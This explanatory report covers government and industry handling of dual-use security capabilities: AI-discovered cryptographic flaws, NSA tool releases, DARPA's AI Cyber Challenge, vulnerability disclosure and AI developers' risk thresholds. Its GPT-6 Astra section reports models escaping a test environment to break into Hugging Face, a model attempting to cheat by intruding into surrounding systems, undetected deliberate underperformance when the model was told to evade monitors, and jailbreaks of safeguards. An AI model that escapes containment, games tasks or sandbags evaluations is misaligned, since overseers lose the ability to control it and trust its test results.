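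Key-length arithmetic applies only if the attacker has no better method than trying every key. Public-key encryption is more exposed because its keys have a mathematical structure that someone may learn to exploit. For example, the best published attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common public-key system, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If someone found a method that took only 2⁶⁴ steps, the square root of that number, a machine doing 90 billion steps a second would finish in six and a half years, and a thousand such machines would finish in under three days. Web browsers and messaging apps use public-key methods to agree on AES keys, so a weakness in public-key encryption also exposes data encrypted with AES.

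Anthropic and OpenAI have said little about the weaknesses they found while testing unreleased models. In their statement of 5 December, they said that the flaws had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These standards are newer public-key algorithms that NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, and they use different mathematics. The companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

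Governments have confirmed the outline. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the same move immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other US bodies that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own release nonetheless called them, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two statements are compatible because adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, as the NSA pointed out, and military secrets may need to last for decades. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. The centre said it concerned algorithms now in use.

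Nobody has officially named those algorithms, including the NSA (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), but the agency's guidance told operators which encryption methods to find and remove. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought, and that the attack needed no quantum computer. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda was making an educated guess, and Prince was giving cautious advice rather than a technical account. Still, officials could hardly tell defenders what to replace without hinting to attackers where to look.

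The industry seems to have heeded the warning. Eight large technology companies backed it the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their own plans.

### The NSA's request to stop

The account of a pause in research comes mainly from anonymous sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to stop this work and to confine any future research to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a Reuters story of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, and that Google's research had been nearly at a standstill since November. One source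 said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, who could not confirm that every company had paused, reported that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

The scope of the pause is also unclear. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on the mathematics of lattices, which underlies some of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic may have finished that work before October, or the pause may not have covered it.

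According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering three further measures. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers, and the NSA would see significant findings first. The NSA has shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions.

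VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the research. That risk is a reason to stop the work as well as its publication, because spies can take unpublished notes and the companies are responsible for their own security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that it was right for officials to decide who sees what, and when.

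*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for a narrower restriction. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond to a flaw in a system already in use. She objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she sees no reason to assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though it has no obvious stake in this dispute.

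A pause could also leave flaws in the new standards undiscovered while everyone is moving to them. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a related point in July, just after Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum standard (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was still choosing the replacements. His caveat was that AI might go on to undermine all of them.

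The pause does more harm the sooner others could make the same discoveries. One Reuters source said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up much of the time in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort was bound to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. History partly supports him, but the time to rediscovery has varied widely, with Cocks's method taking about four years and IBM's taking 16. Even a few months would help if defenders used them to replace the affected systems. Theft could eliminate that time, which is the strongest reason for the officials' caution.

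### Compared with the review scheme of 1981

Inman also began by asking for cooperation, but he asked for less.

| | Scheme recommended in 1981 | Request and proposals reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA wanted | To see papers before publication | A pause in research, then a first look at significant findings |
| Whom it approached | Researchers in general | Leading AI companies |
| Legal force | None | The pause was a request; the status of the proposed rules is unknown |
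| Disputes | An advisory committee, with authors free to publish | No procedure made public |

The NSA is in a stronger position than it was in 1981, when anyone with mathematical training could do the work it was worried about and the researchers it approached built their careers on publishing. The 2026 findings came from unreleased models at a few companies, which had already decided not to publish their methods. In this respect, the request is more like the one to IBM than the one to universities. The main difference from IBM's case is that several capable groups, some of them abroad, are now working on the same problems.

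The government's aim has also changed since the 1990s, when it limited how well the public could protect itself and so made everyone who obeyed the rules less secure. In 2026 it is urging the public to adopt stronger encryption while restricting knowledge of how to break the old kind. Delaying the release of that knowledge is easier to justify, and the delay could end once most systems have moved to the new standards. Even then, traffic that adversaries have already recorded will remain exposed.

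The proposed clearances would probably be the hardest part to defend. The companies employ many foreigners, and one Reuters source said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. Something similar happened in 1987, when the US Army imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir. They had already presented the work at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order. A binding rule would probably also revive the constitutional question from Bernstein's case, at least where it stopped researchers from publishing.

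## How government agencies publish tools they built or paid for

An agency that keeps a program secret can usually choose when to publish it, unless someone steals it first. Outsiders who want the same tool must write their own. The agency has less control over a secret idea, because someone else can have the same idea.

In the United States, release takes roughly five steps. A developer or manager proposes it. Reviewers check whether the code, its comments or its manuals reveal anything classified, such as the agency's targets or sources. Lawyers work out who owns the code and choose a licence. The agency then publishes the code, and somebody has to maintain it. The legal step can be slow because, although US copyright law doesn't protect what federal employees write as part of their jobs, contractors can hold copyrights and patents in their share of the work. A 2016 White House policy required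 agencies to publish at least a fifth of their new custom code during a three-year trial. It exempted national security systems, so the NSA's releases are mostly voluntary.

### SELinux: a research project that others took over

In December 2000 the NSA published Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a set of changes to Linux, the free operating system. Linux normally decides what a program may do based mainly on the user account it runs under. If attackers take over a web server that has an administrator's rights, they can read or change almost anything on the machine. SELinux adds a second check, in which every program and file has a label and a central policy lists which programs may use which files. Linux blocks anything the policy doesn't allow, so a hijacked web server can still read its web pages but can't open the password file.

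NSA researchers had studied such controls through the 1990s with the University of Utah and a company called Secure Computing, and they wanted to show that the controls could work in a mainstream operating system. Classification review was probably easy, because the tool is purely defensive and the researchers had already described much of its design in academic papers. Ownership was harder to resolve, because Secure Computing held patents on the labelling method and users needed its public assurance that it would not enforce them against the open-source version. The choice of licence was already settled, because Linux's own licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the source code on the same terms.

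In 2001, NSA researchers presented SELinux to the main Linux developers. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, did not want to commit Linux to one security design, so developers first built a general interface that SELinux and its rivals could plug into. Developers added SELinux to the main version in 2003. Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, switched it on by default in 2005, and Google enforced it throughout Android in 2014. Companies like these took on much of the maintenance. Many administrators turned SELinux off, because a policy that fails to allow some legitimate activity can stop ordinary software from working.

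### Ghidra: from classified tool to college courses

Ghidra is a tool for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled machine code. It translates that code back into something close to what the programmer wrote. Defenders use it to study malicious software, and attackers can use it to look for flaws in commercial products.

According to ADTmag's *NSA Releases Java-Based Reverse Engineering Tool* (2019), the NSA built Ghidra so that teams of analysts could work together on large programs, and had used it for more than a decade before releasing it. CyberScoop reported that Ghidra moved from classified use to military analysts and contractors working in sensitive but unclassified settings, and then to the public. Outsiders already knew the name because in 2017 WikiLeaks had published CIA documents that mentioned it. *NSA Researchers Talk Development, Release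 of Ghidra SRE Tool* (Sheridan, 2019) reports that the NSA offered the finished program for download in March 2019 and released it as open source on 4 April. The public archive started with the current code and left out the NSA's internal history of changes, which would have given reviewers much more to check.

Many users wondered whether Ghidra contained a backdoor that would give the NSA access to their computers. Rob Joyce, the NSA adviser who presented the tool, said it had none and that security experts were the last people anyone should try one on.

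Matthew Hickey, a security researcher, soon found that Ghidra accepted commands from other computers when running in debugging mode, according to Help Net Security's *NSA unveils Ghidra reverse engineering tool at RSA Conference 2019* (2019). He published a one-line fix for the flaw.

The release of Ghidra probably added little risk. Serious attackers could already buy or pirate IDA Pro, a similar commercial tool that students and small firms often could not afford. The NSA reported in 2023 that people had downloaded Ghidra hundreds of thousands of times in the first days, and that it had become a staple of college courses.

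### The AI Cyber Challenge: publication as a condition of entry

An agency that pays others to build a tool can decide before any code exists whether the tool will be released. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, did this with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", which use AI to find and repair software flaws without human help. To compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems, according to DARPA (2024).

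Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. Several of them belonged to finalist teams, but they also had the organisers' records. The teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, which the organisers made from real open-source software such as the file-transfer tool curl. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. Each team got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for large language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws. Most were new ones modelled on past flaws, so that the models could not recall the answers from training data.

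| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program crash or misbehave, proving the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report correctly linking these items for one flaw | up to 7, with a penalty of up to 7 for wrong links |

Late submissions, except for the linked reports, earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. Teams also lost part of their score for inaccurate submissions, about 6% if half were wrong. The organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs, so a repair that blocked only one harmful input could fail. Repairs earned about three times as many points as proofs, which encouraged teams to focus on defence. The systems still have offensive uses, because an input that crashes a program can be the starting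 point for an exploit.

The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Atlanta gained much of its lead after its two closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through.

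Zhang and colleagues later tried simpler tools on the same flaws. A fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general coding assistant running a model from early 2025, correctly repaired 33 when the researchers gave it a proof of each flaw. These tests were easier than the contest because the researchers pointed each tool at the right place. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, often ones that required input in a complicated format. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement.

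The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially announced 18 flaws and 11 repairs. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws, of which the systems repaired 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which were not security problems. For example, the makers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, already warn users to expect errors from malformed files. The later counts are probably more reliable, because specialists had checked the findings by then.

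The average cost of $152 per task that DARPA reported is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows, so it can't be compared directly with the thousands of dollars that companies often pay for a reported flaw. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions, far more than the number of flaws. Dividing the same total by the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA said the teams had repaired gives about $6,600 each. That overstates what a single system would cost, since seven teams worked on the same tasks, but it is a better guide to the cost of a repair.

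### What became of the contest systems in 2026

Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and the other three did so later. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven and found them largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The systems relied on the contest's cloud setup, which the organisers had shut down. Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine new software without its original setup. However, three teams had released standalone versions, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. In May 2026, a presentation at an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) event described the published systems as "largely unmaintained" (OpenSSF, *OSS-CRS*, 2026).

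Chin and colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech, built a common framework called OSS-CRS to solve this problem. It runs the systems on ordinary computers, limits their spending and lets them share results. OpenSSF accepted it as an early-stage project in April, which brought mentoring and community support, according to Georgia Tech (2026). By then Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, which has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, including Ghidra. Woeste reports that maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and repaired 36.

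After the final, DARPA set aside $1.4 million to pay teams that used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which now sells its system, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others thought their own staff were enough.

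Wrong repairs are a more serious obstacle to unattended use. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written repairs by hand and found 20–40% of them wrong, although they had passed every automatic test. When Zhang and colleagues tried simpler AI tools on the contest's flaws, some of the repairs stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the error that caused it. Maintainers therefore still have to read the repairs, and their time is often scarcer than computing power.

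The published code is also only part of each system. Most finalists relied on commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one used an open-source model that it had trained further. Anyone can copy the code from DARPA's open release, but these companies can still withdraw the models it calls or block some of its requests.

### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

The contest's organisers reported real flaws to the people who could fix them. But an intelligence agency that finds a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw those people don't know about, may prefer to use it for spying. Everyone else who runs the software then stays exposed, including people in the agency's own country. The US government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" are the interests that different departments have at stake.

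*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the rules. Ten bodies sit on the review board: the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA is part of the Defense Department's delegation and also runs the secretariat. A White House official oversees the process.

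An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation, and the other agencies have five working days to respond. If they cannot agree, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. They consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the software's maker could fix it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known. The policy favours disclosure unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw, and the board reviews each flaw it keeps secret once a year.

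Agencies do not have to submit flaws to the board if the flaws are covered by agreements with foreign partners or connected to certain sensitive operations. The details of these exceptions are classified. Flaws found through open, government-funded research are also exempt, probably including those from the AI Cyber Challenge.

The government publishes little about the outcomes. When it released the policy in 2017, it promised yearly figures for flaws withheld and flaws disclosed, according to Dark Reading. Congress later required a yearly report, but only an appendix has to be unclassified. Senator Ron Wyden published the first such appendix, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them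 came from reconsidering earlier years' cases, so the government had presumably withheld about a quarter of the total before disclosing them. Outsiders can't tell whether disclosure is the norm without knowing how many flaws the government still withholds. The law also requires the number of disclosed flaws known to have been fixed, but ODNI replied that the intelligence agencies do not collect this information.

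AI could overwhelm this process. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the VEP must change to handle a coming surge of flaws found by AI. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote the paper with the cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey. The contest results support this concern, since the teams found 83 flaws in about seven months, more than twice as many as the VEP disclosed in a year. A separate federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle now coordinates repairs of flaws that AI finds (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*).

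### EternalBlue: a secret the NSA could not keep

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. They also said staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The government has never said whether the flaw went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

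In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and spread between computers by itself. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, according to the White House.

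Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry struck, so many victims could have protected themselves by installing it. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of weeks to do so, but it would have meant losing the intelligence gathered through the flaw. The case also shows a weakness in judging a flaw by how soon others will find it. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 6% of a typical stockpile of such flaws within a year. That low rate is a reason to keep a flaw secret, but it doesn't account for the risk that someone steals the stockpile.

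### Do agencies publish only what they no longer need?

Some evidence supports sceptics' suspicion that agencies give away tools only after the tools have stopped being valuable. Ghidra had a capable commercial rival and its name had already leaked, while SELinux has little use in an attack. The NSA has not published its working exploits in the same way. The ten older flaws disclosed in 2023 may also have stopped being useful, although the published figures are not enough to tell.

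The NSA replies that sharing a tool makes it more useful to the agency itself. In a statement quoted in TechHQ's *NSA releases reverse engineering tool Ghidra*, it said it would be able to hire people who already knew the program and could contribute sooner. Joyce told CyberScoop that he expected outsiders to build new features and work with the NSA on improvements. In Black Hat's *Understanding NSA's Quest to Open Source Ghidra*, one of the developers described giving a lecture on Ghidra at a local university. The NSA has also kept developing Ghidra in public, which suggests it has not abandoned the tool.

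The benefit to outside users is easier to confirm than the benefit to the NSA's hiring, on which the agency has published no figures. Outsiders have found and reported flaws in Ghidra, and SELinux now protects billions of phones. Releasing the tools could bring these benefits even if the NSA gave up nothing valuable. DARPA's contest fits the sceptics' account less well, because DARPA promised to publish the systems while they were still new. But DARPA funds research and does not gather intelligence, so it had no secret advantage to lose by publishing them.

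## The tests applied before a restricted capability is released

Before President Clinton ended the limit on civilian GPS accuracy, officials asked how much an enemy could already do with correction stations, and whether US forces could deny the signal in one region. The US government's review board for software flaws considers similar questions. For most dual-use technologies, a release decision depends on how capable the system is, whether its safeguards hold, what it adds to existing tools, whether defenders are ready, and whether the release can be undone. Outsiders can check the answers only if the questions are specific.

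| Question | A form that someone could check | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is it? | Can it do a named harmful task with its safeguards off and good tools attached? | Benchmarks, expert trials on real targets, outside tests |
| Do the safeguards hold? | How much time and skill does it take to get the same task done with the safeguards on? | Attacks by hired testers, records of real misuse |
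| What does it add (marginal risk)? | How much more can an attacker do than with a named set of existing tools? | Trials with and without the system, surveys of what people can already get |
| Are defenders ready? | How many of the exposed systems have a fix, and when will the rest get one? | Repair records, lists of flaws still awaiting a fix |
| Can the holder undo it? | Who can switch it off, how fast, and what would users keep? | The form of release, a real or rehearsed shutdown |

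Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous models, therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, using the best tools available. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance.

The answers also depend on one another. Good safeguards can make up for high capability in a hosted model, but they do little if the developer publishes the weights, so the decision to publish them rests mostly on capability and marginal risk. The test of defenders' readiness is the least developed. OpenAI's framework defines dangerous levels of cyber capability in some detail, but it sets no level of readiness that defenders must reach before a release. On defence, it mainly commits the company to contribute to better policies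 and tools.

### Satellite images: checking what is already on sale

The clearest legal test of marginal risk comes from the satellite imaging industry. A company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to operate an imaging satellite from the United States. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the federal rule for these licences, has three tiers based on whether comparable images are already available.

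| Tier | Who already offers comparable images | Conditions on the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone without a US licence, such as a foreign company | Standard conditions |
| 2 | Only companies with US licences | Also, obey temporary orders to limit collecting or distributing images |
| 3 | Nobody | Also, any temporary conditions written for that satellite |

Images count as available if private buyers can get them readily and consistently. Two sets of images count as comparable if customers could use one in place of the other. Officials consider resolution, the number of colour bands, how often the satellite photographs a place and at what time of day. Suppose a company plans to sell images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. If a foreign company already sells comparable images, the satellite goes into Tier 1, even if its images would be useful to an army.

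Tiers 1 and 2 probably differ in who could still sell images in a crisis. If every seller has an American licence, the government can order them all to stop temporarily. Once a foreign company sells the same kind of images, that order mostly costs American companies business.

The Defense and State departments have 21 days to propose Tier 3 conditions. Each condition initially lasts at most a year, starting when officials first get images good enough to judge what the satellite can do. The Commerce Department can extend it twice, to a total of three years. Any longer extension requires a personal request from the secretary of defense or state. Commerce must consider whether the risk is "specific and compelling", whether the condition would work and whether a milder one would do. But it has to accept the other two departments' findings on these points unless it escalates the dispute, which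 weakens this check.

Satellites move to lower tiers as foreign technology improves. The government can't move a satellite to a higher tier unless the operator asks to change the licence. *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* says the rule would end most restrictions on how companies operate their satellites, including limits on resolution, and stop the government from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it.

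### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Comparing AI models is harder than buying a satellite image and measuring it, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines for marginal risk, including what people can do unaided, models from an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

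OpenAI's framework uses more than one baseline. A model reaches its High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, so the test includes all the help AI has added since then. Another clause ties the baseline to competitors' releases, and lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

A company that uses a competitor's model as the baseline has to show that the model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would add little harm. Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, doubt that companies can do this reliably. Developers have trouble measuring even their own models, and competitors keep some safeguards confidential.

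Even with good information, the argument works for misuse only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to gain nothing from using both, because models have different strengths. The argument is weaker still for loss of control. If each of two models had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing the second would nearly double the total risk, to about 2%.

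### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which stricter protections are required. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

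For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI may release a High model once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do harm from inside the company. When OpenAI wrote this version of its framework in April 2025, it had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and it committed to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

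OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, weighs the test scores along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, which was still in development, was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it secured its research systems.

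On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after early tests of Astra and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of projects and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, were still paused. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

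OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit writing, but it may have memorized some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, all disclosed too recently to be in that data. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several other comparisons.

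| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what compiled programs do, with four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind that isolates AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Irregular, an outside security company, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. OpenAI ran the others.

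OpenAI's own experts also tested, in a laboratory, whether Astra could attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. After 29 hours it had built an attack that broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary account.

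On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The published evidence leaves some doubt, because the first condition requires success against "many" well-defended systems and the experts' trials covered only two. Irregular's tests also found flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading, which was sensible because wrongly calling a model Critical wastes time and money, while failing to identify a Critical model could leave dangerous abilities unguarded.

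OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused far more jailbreak attempts than Sol had. Four private companies attacked the safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits. Unlike real attackers, the search could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and kept testing.

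It also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, each model faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. This doesn't undermine the Critical finding, since Astra's scores were high. But a low score from a similar model would be weaker evidence of safety, and monitoring of Astra's reasoning is less dependable than it was for Sol. OpenAI reported this decline in *Safety overview* (2026) and noted that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

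The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a confidential report, which the system card publicly summarises. OpenAI's leadership then approved the release, and Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first and that paying customers would get it "in the coming days".

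OpenAI first limited Astra's strongest cyber uses to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through Daybreak, its programme for vetted users. This restriction partly made up for defenders not being ready. When Astra came out, OpenAI was still reporting the two new V8 flaws to the people who could fix them. Astra also runs on OpenAI's own service, so the company can block more uses later or withdraw the model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate security work.

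### How Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's criteria compared

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models in judging risk. Like OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's policy of May 2025 tied required safeguards to capability thresholds and allowed the company to lower those safeguards because of a competitor. Anthropic could do this if a competitor was about to pass a threshold with a model that lacked equivalent protections, whereas OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that a competitor had already developed or released such a model. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate it.

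Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 put more weight on what the whole industry did. It described some protections as much less valuable to society unless all the relevant companies adopted them. It also allowed weaker security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of less secure public models. This resembles the satellite rule's availability test, except that the company applies the test to its own models.

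Anthropic and OpenAI have applied stricter protections before they were certain that a model needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" measures while still working out whether the model had passed the threshold for them. OpenAI did much the same with Astra on 7 August. Anthropic also went beyond its written criteria when it withheld Mythos Preview.

### Objections and the developers' replies

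Unlike satellite companies, AI developers mostly judge their own products. OpenAI chose most of the tests for Astra, interpreted the results and decided the safeguards were good enough, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't easily tell how independent its internal reviewers are. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

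OpenAI says it brings in outside testers, publishes its results and has a board committee to oversee its decisions. The Astra case gives this some support. OpenAI published Irregular's less dramatic findings along with its own, and it gave its product a label that delayed the release and probably alarmed some customers. But outsiders have less evidence for checking OpenAI's decision that its safeguards were sufficient than for checking its decision that the model was dangerous.

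Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the release only of models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version allowed the release of models rated High if they had sufficient safeguards. It also stopped covering persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit its definition of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document was a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. It also objected that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to models rated Critical.

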